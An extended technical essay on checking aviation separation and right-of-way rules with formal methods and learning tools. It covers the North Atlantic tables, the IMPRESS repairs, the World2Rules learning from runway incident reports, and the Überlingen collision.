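Many checking programs represent each condition as a true-or-false variable. Let p stand for "A is at or below 280" and q for "A is above 450". If the program treats p and q as unrelated, it will try every combination, including the one in which both are true. Columns 1 and 3 then both apply, and the program reports a contradiction between their results, 1,000 feet and 4,000 feet. This contradiction can't occur in practice, because no aircraft can be at or below 28,000 feet and above 45,000 feet at the same time.

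In the tables by Day and colleagues, all the conditions on A's flight level are in one row, which shows that they concern the same quantity. Fusion uses the numbers in the row to divide the flight levels into ranges, exactly one of which applies at any moment. It also has to add the range between 280 and 450, which no entry in the row mentions. Without that range, it would miss three of the four default cases. Newer tools use SMT solvers, programs that decide whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all be true at once, so they can determine on their own that no number is both at most 280 and above 450. *Completeness and Consistency of Tabular Requirements* applies such a solver to tables of requirements in Simulink, a widely used engineering package, where engineers can check a table before the system is built.

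Arithmetic doesn't remove every false alarm. Fusion listed cases in which an aircraft was in level flight and also in a cruise climb, a slow climb that continues through the cruise. Pelletier pointed out that this is impossible, and the group added it to the specification as a background fact. If E stands for all such facts and c₁ to c₄ for the conditions of the four columns, the two tests become:

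- Overlap: E ∧ c₁ ∧ c₃ must be impossible, and likewise for every other pair of columns with different results.
- Coverage: the missing cases are the situations in which E ∧ ¬(c₁ ∨ c₂ ∨ c₃ ∨ c₄) is true.

Each fact added to E removes situations from both searches. If a fact is false, the program will silently skip situations that can occur, so each fact needs a recorded source and owner, like any other assumption.

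### Fifteen minutes or twenty

Fusion found contradictions in two parts of the specification. One is a table of longitudinal separation, which covers pairs of aircraft flying in the same direction, except those in which both are turbojets or both are supersonic.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have reported over a common point | yes | any | |
| Their tracks are the same or diverge | yes | any | |
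| Both are on one of the listed routes | any | yes | |
| Minutes required | 15 | 20 | 30 |

According to Donat, the listed routes connect the United States, Canada and Bermuda to the Caribbean, and the United States and Canada to Bermuda.

Suppose two propeller aircraft fly from New York to Bermuda at the same height and on the same track, and the second reports over the same navigation point 17 minutes after the first. Both columns apply. Column 1 requires 15 minutes between the aircraft and column 2 requires 20, so they are separated under column 1 but not under column 2.

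Both readings make sense. The special rule may reduce the usual 30 minutes to 20 on these routes, while pairs that have reported over a common point still need only 15. Or it may replace the general rule altogether, so that every pair on these routes needs 20. An engineer can write either reading into the table by adding one condition to one column. Requiring 20 minutes for every pair is more cautious but reduces the route's capacity. A programmer has no authority to choose between the two readings.

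Running the rules as software would not have revealed the contradiction. In the notation that Day and colleagues used, the computer takes the first column that applies, which here gives 15 minutes. If the columns were in the opposite order, it would give 20. Pseudo-code works the same way, because a program tests its conditions in order and stops at the first that fits. Two control centres could each have programmed the document faithfully and still disagreed about whether the aircraft flying to Bermuda needed 15 minutes or 20.

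The other contradiction concerns lateral separation. On certain routes outside MNPS airspace, including those between the Iberian peninsula and the Azores, aircraft must be 90 miles apart. Aircraft that meet the navigation specification and have part of their route in MNPS airspace must be 60 miles apart. In the formal text, both rules apply to two such aircraft that have not yet entered the airspace but will later. If they are 75 miles apart, they meet the 60-mile requirement but violate the 90-mile one.

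Pelletier compared these results with the official document, in case the pseudo-code had caused them, and concluded that the official text was ambiguous. A fourth edition had appeared by the time the group published, but they had not yet checked whether it removed the ambiguity.

### Swapping the two aircraft

The separation between two aircraft should not depend on which one is labeled A. Fusion tests this by swapping A and B throughout a table and comparing the result with the original. In the vertical table, the swap turns column 1 into column 2 and column 3 into column 4, so the table is symmetric.

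The test can also catch gaps that a default hides. Suppose column 2 were missing from the table. The remaining columns would still be consistent, and every pair would still get an answer. But for one aircraft at level 270 and another at 290, the table would require 1,000 feet if the lower aircraft were A and 2,000 feet if it were B.

Day and colleagues found no errors in the minima this way, but they found that the symmetry of many tables depends on the primitives. For example, "reported over a common point" has to mean the same for A and B as for B and A. This is obvious to a controller, but they note that a software developer might not know it. "First aircraft", another primitive, presumably means the one in front. If a developer took it to mean the first of the two in the computer's list, the separation would depend on the order of the list.

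Right-of-way rules need a different test. Swapping the labels of the two aircraft should also swap which label must give way, so if A gives way to B under one labelling, B should give way to A under the other.

### The A-7 and TCAS II

A year earlier, Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw (1996), in *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications*, ran similar checks on the requirements document for the flight software of the A-7, a US Navy attack aircraft. Two teams had already reviewed the document carefully. One was made up of computer scientists, including one of the three researchers, and the other of the engineers who maintained the software.

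The first experiment covered 36 tables with 98 rows. The program reported 19 errors, of which 17 were real, all of them missing cases. Nine occurred because the variable Slewing could take three values but the tables covered only two. Three more occurred because a revision of the document divided steering into four phases instead of three, but some of the tables were not updated.

According to Heitmeyer and colleagues, reviewers overlook missing cases more easily than contradictions. A contradiction is visible in the table itself, but to notice a missing case, the reader has to know every value that a variable can take, and the document gave this information on other pages or not at all. The same mistake can happen in aviation law. When the European Commission added a definition for vertical take-off aircraft, any existing table with a row for each type of aircraft lacked a row for the new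 type.

The second experiment looked for contradictions in three much larger tables, which specify when the software switches from one mode to another. The program found 57 overlaps among their 700 rows. In one, a single event could switch the navigation system into either of two modes. The researchers didn't confirm all 57, but they consider many to be certain errors and think a few probably involve events that can't happen. Many of the overlaps in the weapons table were already in the prose documents it was based on. The two experiments together took 245 seconds of computing.

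Heimdahl and Leveson similarly checked the requirements for TCAS II, a version of the collision-avoidance system. Their specification describes the device as a machine that moves between states, with a table for each move. The specification is complete if at least one move is always possible, and consistent if two different moves are never possible at once. According to Heitmeyer and colleagues, the tool used for these checks found errors in large parts of the specification that an extensive manual review had missed. It also raised false alarms about conditions containing mathematical functions, for the same reason as in the example of the two flight levels.

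Experts had already reviewed all three documents, but the programs still found faults in every one. The checks take seconds or minutes, so there is little reason to skip them once a formal version exists. It is less clear how many faults to expect in other aviation rules, because the A-7 and TCAS documents specify software, and only the North Atlantic minima are rules for people.

### Requirements that no system can meet

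A set of requirements can pass the overlap test and still be impossible to build. Realisability is the property that some system could satisfy all the requirements whatever its environment does. The following two requirements for a collision alarm lack it:

1. If the other aircraft turns towards this one, the alarm must have sounded one second earlier.
2. The alarm must not sound unless the other aircraft turns towards this one a second later.

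With steps of one second, and with X for "at the next step", they become:

□ ( X turnsTowards → alarm )

□ ( alarm → X turnsTowards )

The two requirements don't contradict each other, because anyone with a recording of the other aircraft's whole flight could mark the seconds at which the alarm should have sounded and satisfy both. But no design can guarantee both in flight, because the system has to sound the alarm or stay silent before the other pilot acts. The other aircraft may fly straight on after an alarm, which violates the second requirement, or turn without one, which violates the first.

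Each requirement is easy to meet by itself, the first with an alarm that always sounds and the second with one that never does. The engineers could relax the second requirement to let the alarm sound whenever the other aircraft is so close that a turn would be dangerous. They could also assume that other aircraft broadcast every turn a second in advance, but then the system meets its requirements only where that assumption is true.

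NASA's FRET tool can check realisability. It divides the requirements into groups of related ones and analyses each group separately using Kind 2, a model checker that relies on an SMT solver. Small groups are faster to check, and if the requirements in different groups don't affect the same outputs, a conflict can arise only within a group.

*Plenty to FRET About* reports a recent use of this check on a robot that helps people to dress. The check found that one requirement made the robot confirm a command outright, while two others required it to use several means of communication first. The researchers changed the requirements and ran the check again, because any change can create a new conflict. But they checked each category of requirements separately, so they could have missed conflicts between categories. FRET also ignores probabilities at this stage, so it treats a requirement that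 has to hold only 95% of the time as if it always had to hold.

The published uses of FRET in aviation concern components. *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, for example, includes requirements for an aircraft engine controller, and FRET can translate these requirements into a form that Kind 2 accepts. Nobody seems to have published a realisability check of the Rules of the Air or of separation minima. Anyone doing such a check would have to decide which variables the system controls and which belong to its environment, because those documents don't specify this.

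Donat ran into this when he generated tests from the North Atlantic tables. The tables define when two aircraft are separated but don't require any system to do anything. He added the requirement that the system report two aircraft as separated exactly when they are. Once the contradictions are gone, a computer with the right data can always meet that requirement. A requirement to keep all aircraft separated is much harder to meet, because an aircraft with a failed engine may have to descend through the levels of the traffic below it, and no instruction from a controller can prevent that.

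### Three aircraft at one point

Overlap tests, symmetry tests, and the theorem that two aircraft never both have the right-of-way all apply to two aircraft at a time. Rules that work for every pair can still fail with three aircraft.

Suppose three drones fly at the same height and speed towards one point, each 3 nautical miles away from it. With the point at (0, 0) and coordinates in nautical miles, A is at (0, −3) and flies north, on a track of 0 degrees. B is to the north-west at (−2.6, 1.5), on a track of 120 degrees, and C is to the north-east at (2.6, 1.5), on a track of 240 degrees.

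A is flying north, so C, to the east, is on its right and B, to the west, is on its left. Rotating the picture clockwise by 120 degrees moves A to B's position, B to C's, and C to A's, so B has A on its right and C has B on its right.

No two of the three aircraft are flying nearly head-on, and none has crossed another's path. Under the rule for converging aircraft, A must give way to C, C to B, and B to A. In each pair exactly one aircraft has the right-of-way, as the theorem guarantees. But each aircraft must give way to another, and the rules don't establish an order in which they could pass.

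The outcome depends on how the drones give way, which the American rule for converging aircraft doesn't specify. If each drone turns right by 30 degrees at once, they circle past the point like cars on a roundabout and stay at least about 2.6 miles apart. If each slows down by the same amount, they still collide, but later. If each stops and hovers until the drone on its right has gone, they all keep hovering until their batteries run low.

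Romani de Oliveira, Pinto Neto and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Air Traffic Management for Advanced Air Mobility*, simulated encounters of this kind at Boeing. Their aircraft fly along the lines of a triangular grid, all at the same speed, and can turn only where lines meet. Simple right-of-way rules keep any two aircraft apart, but no longer guarantee separation when a third is nearby. The researchers argue that extra rules for particular configurations can't restore the guarantee, because the number of configurations grows too fast. They think each aircraft needs a unique priority, so that there is always an order among them.

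Researchers compared three ways of resolving conflicts between aircraft. In the first, each aircraft followed the right-of-way rules by itself, with some added logic and a fixed order of priority. In the second, nearby aircraft negotiated each step. In the third, a central computer planned every route in advance. The researchers tested 13,840 configurations of three aircraft and 122,415 of four.

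Failures occurred only among aircraft that followed rules on their own. Some groups of three or four repeated a cycle of avoiding manoeuvres that returned them all to their starting positions, and they would have continued until they ran out of fuel. In some cases with four aircraft, two reached the same place at the same time. The grid is a crude model of airspace, as the researchers acknowledge, and in real airspace such a case would not always mean a collision. These failures occurred even though the aircraft had more guidance than the right-of-way rules give.

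An engineer can search for such cycles by running a model checker on a model of three or more aircraft. Each additional aircraft multiplies the number of states, and finding no cycles with three aircraft doesn't prove that there are none with four. In the Boeing simulations, aircraft that followed the rules by themselves never lost separation in groups of three.

### Errors and omissions that pass every check

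The North Atlantic specification also contains apparent mistakes that none of its checks could detect. The printed definition counts two aircraft as vertically separated if the difference between their flight levels is greater than the number in the vertical table. But flight levels are in hundreds of feet, and the table is in feet. Two aircraft at levels 330 and 350 are 2,000 feet apart, yet the formula compares 20 with 2,000 and classifies them as too close. Taken literally, it would never classify any two aircraft as vertically separated.

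Even with the units corrected, the formula would wrongly reject spacing equal to the minimum, because it requires the difference to be greater than the minimum. Aircraft that cruise at assigned levels are often exactly that far apart.

Donat's version, published a year later, still contains the mistake about units. One of his automatically generated tests requires two flight levels above 450 that differ by more than 4,000, which no engineer could supply. Trying the formula on one real pair of aircraft would have exposed the mistake. A British group later used real flights to test its own formal version of oceanic separation rules.

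A similar error seems to affect two limits on speed difference in a table for jets. They are given as Mach 0.6 and 0.3, while the limits in a neighbouring table are between 0.02 and 0.06. The speeds of two ordinary jets on the same route hardly ever differ by Mach 0.3, so the columns with shorter separations would almost never apply. An overlap test would not reveal this error because it works equally well with either set of numbers.

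The checks also can't detect what the tables leave out. Day and colleagues state that their analysis covers only combinations of the entries in the rows and can't determine whether a table's author has omitted some aspect of the decision. They therefore call the whole specification complete only on the assumptions that every table includes the right conditions and that every primitive has a value in every situation. For example, a program that checks the longitudinal table will cover both answers to "have both reported over a common point", but not a third case in which the controller received only half of a garbled report.

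The four rows of the vertical table cover two flight levels and whether each aircraft is supersonic. An expert can go through the default cases and declare the table complete with respect to those rows. The fourth edition of the North Atlantic document then introduced reduced vertical separation minima, under which aircraft with sufficiently accurate height-keeping equipment may fly 1,000 feet apart at levels where the old table requires 2,000. Fusion would report nothing new about the old table after that change, because none of the table's rows records what equipment an aircraft carries.

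## Testing the rules against experts and traffic records, and repairing them

By April 1997, controllers over the eastern North Atlantic were clearing airliners to fly 1,000 feet apart vertically at heights where the older rules required 2,000. Running real flight plans through a formal version of the older rules showed that they were out of date, which consistency checks could not reveal.

That formal version was the Conflict Prediction Specification. Researchers at City University in London wrote it in the early 1990s for National Air Traffic Services (NATS), which runs British air traffic control, in a project called FAROAS. McCluskey, Porteous and colleagues (1995), in *A Requirements Capture Method*, explain that it had to determine whether two planned flights come closer together than the rules allow. They drew mainly on the British controllers' manual, and the rules apply to Shanwick,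 the ocean area managed from Shannon in Ireland and Prestwick in Scotland.

The specification started as about 300 axioms, or statements assumed to be true. Adding facts about airfields and aircraft types brought the total to more than 1,000. The researchers gave their terms long names in near-English so that controllers could read them. Under one axiom, the minimum vertical separation between two aircraft is 4,000 feet if and only if at least one is supersonic and both are above flight level 430.

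### Five checks and what they missed

The researchers expected several kinds of mistake, so they checked the specification in five ways.

1. A parser checked the grammar of every axiom, including whether each term referred to the right kind of object. It found more errors than the researchers could count.
2. A translator turned the axioms into a Prolog program, and the researchers ran test cases with known answers. NATS supplied some of the cases and the researchers devised others.
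3. Air traffic experts read the axioms in structured English at a series of meetings.
4. The researchers proved by hand that the axioms were consistent, by constructing an interpretation in which all of them were true. The proof exposed one error.
5. Experts typed flight plans into a simulator, which reported any conflict and the minimum that the flights would violate.

The tests and the proof revealed fewer errors than the researchers expected, perhaps because the experts had already removed many at the meetings. But the tests exposed two mistakes about height boundaries that the experts had missed. Two more errors emerged at the last meeting, held after the first round of tests. *The Validation of Formal Specifications of Requirements* (McCluskey, Porteous and colleagues, 1996) describes both. One axiom applied the oceanic rules only to flights through Shanwick, when it should have covered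 oceanic airspace in general. The other, the 4,000-foot axiom, originally had 450 where it should have had 430.

The table that Day and colleagues made from a Transport Canada document also has 450 for this limit. Either the British and Canadian documents differed or one of the groups had the wrong number. Consistency checks can't settle this, because each version is internally consistent.

A test could miss such an error. Suppose two supersonic aircraft are at flight levels 440 and 470, 3,000 feet apart. With the limit at 430, they need 4,000 feet, so they are not vertically separated. With the limit at 450, the 4,000-foot minimum doesn't apply to them, and the program would accept 3,000 feet. But if the aircraft are also hundreds of miles apart horizontally, both versions correctly report that there is no conflict, so the test passes even though the vertical rule is wrong.

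A failed test is more informative, but it doesn't show which axiom to correct, because each answer about a pair of flights depends on many axioms. Experts can find the faulty axiom by reading the axioms one at a time, but this took so long that they read only the rules for separation and conflict prediction, not the auxiliary definitions those rules use. McCluskey and colleagues add that experts rarely agree completely and that their understanding changes over time, so even a full reading would not have given a final answer.

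### From a day's flights to a suspect rule

IMPRESS, a successor project at the University of Huddersfield, tried to automate finding and then repairing the faulty axiom. *The application of machine learning tools* (West and McCluskey, 2001) gives the fullest account of the project. The method has seven steps.

1. Translate the axioms into Prolog. Each becomes one or more clauses (a clause is a single "if" rule), and each clause gets a number.
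2. Load the plans of all the flights that controllers cleared on one day. A plan is a chain of straight segments, each with a start and end position, heights, times and a Mach number.
3. Compare each flight with those cleared shortly before it. If there are 500 flights and the program compares each with the previous 20, it makes about 10,000 comparisons.
4. Collect the mismatches. The controllers cleared all these flights, so every pair should be separated. A pair that the program classifies as in conflict is a false positive.
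5. Trace how the program derived each false conflict, and list the clauses it used.
6. Count how many of these faulty derivations each clause appears in. The clauses with the highest counts are the main suspects. The researchers call this blame assignment.
7. Change the suspect clauses so that the false positives disappear and the program still finds the real conflicts. This is theory revision, the automatic alteration of a set of logical rules to fit known examples.

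Step 5 was difficult because the program often finds a conflict by failing to prove something. For example, two aircraft on the same track may need only 10 minutes between them if they meet a certain condition, and 15 if they don't. If the clause for that condition is wrong, the program fails to prove that the aircraft meet it and requires 15 minutes, which can produce a false conflict. A list of the clauses that succeeded would omit the faulty clause, so the researchers extended the tracing program to record failures as well.

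A simple count also flags clauses that are not at fault. The top clause, which states that two flights conflict if a segment of one conflicts with a segment of the other, appears in every derivation of a conflict, right or wrong. The count therefore helps identify which clauses to check, but it does not prove that a clause is faulty.

For step 7, the researchers first tried an existing theory-revision program, FORTE, on part of the specification. FORTE made the rules fit the examples better by deleting conditions that stated what type of object each term referred to, but the altered rules made less sense. The researchers could have protected those conditions from deletion, but preparing the whole specification for FORTE would have made it too large to handle.

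McCluskey and West built their own tool instead and restricted what it could change. In *Towards the Automated Debugging and Maintenance of Logic-based Requirements Models* (1998), they report typically leaving 122 of about 2,000 clauses open to revision. In those clauses, the tool could alter only conditions on ordered quantities such as height, time and speed, where they had found that errors tended to occur. It could widen or narrow a range of values, or replace one comparison with another, such as "later than" with "at or later than".

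### Repairing the 2,000-foot rule

Because vertical separation had changed, the researchers could test the tool on a rule they knew was out of date. They used 660 flights from 15 April 1997.

For example, two of these flights were heading west at Mach 0.86, one at flight level 350 and the other at 340, on routes that met at 57° north, 20° west. The first was due there at 11:22 and the second at 11:18. The specification required them to be 15 minutes apart, or 2,000 feet apart vertically. They were only four minutes and 1,000 feet apart, so the program reported a conflict, although controllers had cleared both flights.

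West and McCluskey count 82 such false positives in about 5,000 comparisons. (The 1998 paper gives 96 in 5,040 for what seems to be the same experiment.) Blame assignment picked out several clauses, including the one that sets the 2,000-foot minimum. If A and C are the flight levels of the two aircraft, the part of that clause for subsonic aircraft was:

2,000 feet required if A > 290 or C > 290

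The tool then looked at the flight levels in the false positives. The lowest was 330 and the highest was 370. On a graph with A on one axis and C on the other, all the false positives lie in a square from 330 to 370 on both axes, and the tool cut this square out of the region where the clause applies:

2,000 feet required if (A > 290 or C > 290) and not (330 ≤ A ≤ 370 and 330 ≤ C ≤ 370)

The two westbound flights, at flight levels 350 and 340, are inside the square, so the clause no longer applies to them. Aircraft at 370 and 380 still need 2,000 feet of separation because one of them is outside the square. The part of the clause for supersonic aircraft did not change.

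To keep the tool from overcorrecting, the researchers also gave it 12 pairs of flights that experts had judged to be in conflict and 12 pairs that the program already classified correctly as separated. Without the conflicting pairs, the tool could have removed every false positive by reducing all the minimum distances to zero.

The reduced minimum was in force at exactly these levels, 330 to 370. The tool inferred this from the traffic records alone, after about two days of processing.

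The repair also depended on some luck with the traffic, because the tool takes its limits from the highest and lowest levels among the false positives. If no false-positive pair that day had included an aircraft at level 370, the square would have ended at 360, and the repaired rule would have been wrong at 370.

In one version, the tool also limited the repair to speeds between Mach 0.80 and 0.86, although the new rule had no such limit. Subsonic aircraft on these routes commonly fly at those speeds, and the tool wrongly made this traffic pattern a condition of the rule. Under that version, an aircraft at Mach 0.79 would still have needed 2,000 feet.

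An engineer would need to check two other points. First, the new clause removes the 2,000-foot minimum from the square but doesn't set a smaller one. Another clause has to require 1,000 feet there, or two aircraft at the same level would have no vertical minimum. Second, the new clause covers all subsonic aircraft, although McCluskey and West describe the new separation as a concession to a certain class of aircraft. The tool couldn't have added the missing condition, because it changes only ordered quantities, and an aircraft's class isn't one. The omission does no harm if other aircraft never fly at those levels, but someone has to record and check that assumption.

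### A misread manual and some false leads

In their second experiment, which used 667 flights from 4 January 1996, the researchers found a mistake in the specification itself. Of 5,070 comparisons, 33 were false positives. The researchers mainly suspected the part on longitudinal separation, for which the specification has nine possible values between 5 and 30 minutes, each with its own conditions.

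The researchers collected 75 cases in which the right answer was 10 minutes. The existing rules gave that answer in 50 of them. The tool tried replacing the comparisons in the suspect clauses and found that changing two clauses raised the number of correct answers to 74.

One of these was clause 1047, which defines when two aircraft have passed a common point that both have already reported. The researchers rechecked the manual and found that they had misread a reference to "the time of the conflict probe", the moment when the controller checks for conflicts. The clause had only ever failed in the faulty derivations, so a simpler method of identifying faulty clauses would have missed it.

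Other false positives had causes that no change to the rules would have cured. The table lists the main ones that the project reported.

| Cause of the false positives | How the researchers found it | What was at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced vertical separation | Blame assignment and revision | The rule, which was out of date |
| Misread "time of the conflict probe" | Blame assignment and revision, then the manual | The researchers' reading |
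| Flights only slightly closer than the minimum | Reading the test log | Probably the geometry, which treats the Earth as locally flat |
| A speed difference of Mach 0.02 computed as 0.0199999 | Reading a full derivation | The translation into Prolog |
| Flights that really were in conflict | Watching them on a graphical display | The test data, which NATS had sent by mistake |

The rounding error shows how easily automatic repair could go wrong. A clause tested whether a speed difference equalled 0.02, and the computer's result was very slightly less. A revision tool might have removed the false positives by lowering the limit in the rule to 0.019. That would have put a strange number in the rule and left the real error in the translator uncorrected. The researchers found the cause by reading derivations that, even in simplified form, ran to 30 or 40 pages.

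Bad test data is more dangerous, because a tool that treats the data as accurate will weaken a correct rule to fit it. Before anyone changed the rules because of those flights, the display showed that they were real conflicts.

### What the error rate measures

In 1998 McCluskey and West reported that the project had reduced errors from about 200 to 10 in every 10,000 tests. The 2001 paper, which covers about 30,000 tests, reports a tenfold reduction in false positives, to less than 0.5%. Neither paper explains why these figures differ. The 1998 paper credits both theory revision and ordinary inspection, but neither paper separates their contributions.

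The low final error rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all the tests were pairs of flights that controllers had cleared, so the right answer was nearly always "separated". Even a useless program that always gave this answer would have made almost no errors.

Cleared flights can reveal a rule that is too strict but not one that is too lax. Suppose the manual requires 15 minutes between two aircraft and the formal rule requires only 5. Every pair that controllers have separated by at least 15 minutes also satisfies the 5-minute rule, so the day's traffic will produce no mismatch. The error would appear only with a pair at least 5 but less than 15 minutes apart, which controllers work to prevent. The researchers had almost unlimited examples of separated flights but only a handful of conflicts, which experts had to construct, so their evidence was weakest for the errors that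 could lead to a collision.

The method also assumes that whatever controllers cleared was correct. If they had habitually accepted 9 minutes where the manual requires 10, the data would have contained a group of false positives, and the tool would have proposed a limit of 9. The 1997 flights would have produced much the same pattern, but there practice had changed because the official rule had changed. The flight plans don't record the rule change, so a person has to look it up.

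The controllers' decisions were not fully independent evidence either. The controllers used an older computer system that helped them find conflicts, and its design documents were among the sources for the specification. If that system applied the manual incorrectly, the same mistake could have ended up in the specification, and the traffic records could have appeared to confirm it.

### Repairs that a person has to approve

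The repaired 2,000-foot rule was short enough to rewrite as one line above, but the tool's own version was a series of nested, negated conditions in which the square appeared twice. McCluskey and West admit that such repairs are hard to understand, and that someone has to rewrite them by hand in the original logic before they can go into the specification. Repairs this hard to read lose much of what FAROAS had gained by using a language that controllers could read, since an expert can hardly approve a rule without knowing what it means.

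West and McCluskey concluded that these tools must work in a "mixed-initiative" mode, in which a human expert directs them. The tools must also be adapted to each application and used alongside other kinds of checking.

Clause 1047 is the best argument for this view. The tool's change mattered because it led the researchers to recheck the manual and confirm that they had made a mistake. The speed limit in the vertical rule also supports this view, since anyone who knew the new rule would have removed the limit immediately. In both cases, the repair suggested where to look, and a document justified the change.

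The reply still doesn't solve the problem of rules that are too lax. A person can reject a bad suggestion, but the tool won't suggest anything if the traffic never produces a mismatch. To find those errors, the experts have to invent dangerous encounters and check that the rules forbid them, so they will miss any error that appears only in encounters they didn't think of.

### Learning rules from incident reports

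Accident and incident reports provide real examples of dangerous situations. *World2Rules* (Wang, Patrikar and Scherer, 2026) uses them to learn rules for runways without starting from a written rule. The system, built at Carnegie Mellon University, looks for general descriptions of situations in which two aircraft, or an aircraft and a vehicle, are in danger of colliding on the ground.

The dangerous examples come from reports in a Federal Aviation Administration safety database. A large language model reads each report and turns it into simple facts, such as "aircraft A is landing on runway 31L". The safe examples come from recordings of routine traffic. The system draws the recorded movements on a picture of the airport, and a model that can interpret images turns the picture into the same kind of facts. Both models may use only a vocabulary of 13 terms, which experts chose beforehand.

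A program called Popper then searches for logical rules that cover the dangerous examples and none of the safe ones. This technique is inductive logic programming, and the result is code that a person can read. One of the learned rules is:

collision(V0,V1) :- landing_runway(V1,V2), cross_runway(V0,V2).

In words, V0 and V1 are in danger of colliding if V1 is landing on a runway that V0 is crossing.

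Language models make mistakes when they extract facts, and a few false facts can prevent Popper from finding any rule that fits all the examples. The system therefore filters the data in four stages.

1. It checks each set of extracted facts for errors of form and meaning. After three failed attempts it discards the report or picture.
2. It pairs each report with one routine scene and runs Popper on that pair alone. If no rule can tell the dangerous case from the safe one, it discards the pair.
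3. It combines the remaining pairs one at a time, starting with the oldest reports. After each addition, Popper must find rules that are right about every example accepted so far. If it can't, the system removes examples from the new pair, or the whole pair, until it can. If too many pairs are lost this way, it starts again in a random order.
4. It deletes any rule that explains fewer than a fifth as many incidents as the most widely supported rule.

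The system produced 15 rules from 300 incident reports. Wang and colleagues tested the rules on 38 scenarios that they had translated into facts by hand. Twenty-eight were real runway incidents, including a near-collision at New York's JFK airport in 2023, and the researchers constructed the other 10. The 38 scenarios contained 44 dangerous pairs and 44 safe ones.

The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are justified with the share of dangers that the rules detect.

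| Method | F1 score |
|---|---|
| World2Rules, 300 reports | 94.0% |
| GPT-4o writing the rules directly from the reports | 70.4% |
| Popper run once on all the extracted facts, without the second and third filters | 50.8% |
| World2Rules, 10 reports | 52.5% |

With 300 reports, the rules detected 39 of the 44 dangers (88.6%) and raised no false alarms. The second and third filters clearly helped, since the version without them also raised no false alarms, but its score implies that it detected only about 15 dangers. The comparison with a language model is less informative, because GPT-4o is an old model and had only the incident reports, without the routine traffic.

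The researchers also wrote a set of rules by hand in the same vocabulary, and these rules were right about every scenario. They did this to confirm that the vocabulary was adequate, and they rightly don't present the rules as a competing method, since they could see the answers. Still, the result shows that 13 well-chosen terms were enough for people to write down everything this test required. People also extracted the facts used in the test, so the scores don't show how the rules would perform on facts a model extracted from live traffic.

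### What an incident can add to a written rule

When a rule and the data disagree, IMPRESS treats the data as correct and the rule as the likely error, so a bad flight record can make a correct rule wrong. World2Rules instead treats the data as the likely error. If a new report doesn't fit with earlier ones, the system discards some or all of it, even though the report may accurately describe a type of accident that the earlier ones didn't contain.

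This is likely to happen when the vocabulary has no term for the cause of an accident. None of the 13 terms refers to a controller's permission, a distance or a time. If a crew mishears an instruction and crosses a runway with the same movements as in a routine crossing with permission, both cases have the same description in the system's vocabulary. No rule can separate them, so the report looks like noise.

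The last filter has a similar drawback. If the most common pattern explains 50 incidents, the system will delete a rule that explains 9. Wang and colleagues prove that deleting rules can't create a false alarm on the examples used to learn them, but they acknowledge that the remaining rules may no longer cover every incident. Their term for the result, "negative-safe", refers only to false alarms. A rare type of collision is still worth preventing, so an engineer would want to see the deleted rules before accepting the rest.

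The learned rules also describe dangerous situations without assigning duties. The rule about crossing doesn't specify whether the landing aircraft should climb away or the other aircraft should stop, or who should have prevented the situation. It contains no times either, so it can't distinguish a landing aircraft that is about to touch down from one that is still several miles away. Wang and colleagues list the lack of timing information as a limitation. A written rule that no aircraft may taxi without permission applies earlier, before anyone is in danger.

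Many incidents add nothing to the written rules because they involve someone breaking an existing rule. According to Wang and colleagues, an aircraft at JFK in 2023 failed to follow the rule about which runway to cross. A system that learns from this incident will learn that crossing in front of other traffic is dangerous, which the airport's procedures already assumed.

World2Rules treats every recorded scene without an incident as safe, so if crews at an airport regularly do something risky that has not yet caused an incident, the system will learn to allow it.

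Incident reports could still supply the large number of real conflicts that IMPRESS lacked. An engineer could check the reported incidents against a formal version of the written rules and look for any in which nobody had broken a rule. Each of those incidents might reveal a missing rule, and experts could read the report before deciding what the rule should be. Wang and colleagues didn't attempt this because their system has no written rules to compare the incidents with.

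## Deciding which rule wins when two apply

Consistency checks usually look for contradictions within one document. But a crew must follow several sources of instructions at once, including the Rules of the Air, the controller, the operator's manual and cockpit alarms. Each can be consistent by itself and still require something that another forbids. On 1 July 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on both aircraft, after one crew followed the controller and the other followed its collision-avoidance system (TCAS).

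### The last fifty seconds

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructs the collision from the flight recorders, the radio recordings and the memory of one TCAS computer. On a dark night, a Tupolev 154 was flying west and a Boeing 757 north, both at flight level 360. The Zurich controller responsible for them was working alone at two workstations and was busy with a third aircraft.

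TCAS first gives a traffic advisory, which warns the pilots that another aircraft is close. If the danger continues, it gives a resolution advisory (RA), which instructs them to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate so that one crew is instructed to climb and the other to descend.

| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
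| 21:34:49 | The controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly to level 350 | No instruction |
| 21:34:56 | RA to climb, just as the crew starts to descend | RA to descend, which the crew follows |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction | Descending |
| 21:35:10 | Descending | RA to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | Descending | The crew reports a TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't hear it |
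| 21:35:24 | RA to climb faster | Descending |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official role on that flight, pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. The pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The BFU believes that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not already told them to descend. The controller had started speaking seven seconds before the RA, and the crew probably obeyed him because his instruction came first.

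Either source of instructions could have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it. If the Boeing's crew had ignored TCAS and stayed at about 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below. If the Tupolev's crew had climbed as TCAS instructed, the aircraft would have moved apart. Which source has priority therefore matters less than whether every crew gives priority to the same one.

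There are still good reasons to choose TCAS. It recalculated the danger every second, while the controller's radar picture updated only every 12 seconds. At 21:35:12 his screen showed the Boeing at level 359, close enough to 360 to look like level flight. The next update came eight seconds before the collision.

TCAS could also have reversed its advice, but its designers allowed this only under several conditions, to prevent frequent reversals. One condition was that the aircraft had to be more than 100 feet apart vertically already, in the direction of the new advice. The two jets were less than 100 feet apart and descending at almost the same rate, so TCAS did not reverse its advice.

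### What the documents required

The Boeing operator's manual required the crew to start the manoeuvre immediately and never to fly in the opposite direction. They could disregard an RA only if they had positively identified the other aircraft and were certain they did not need to change their flight path.

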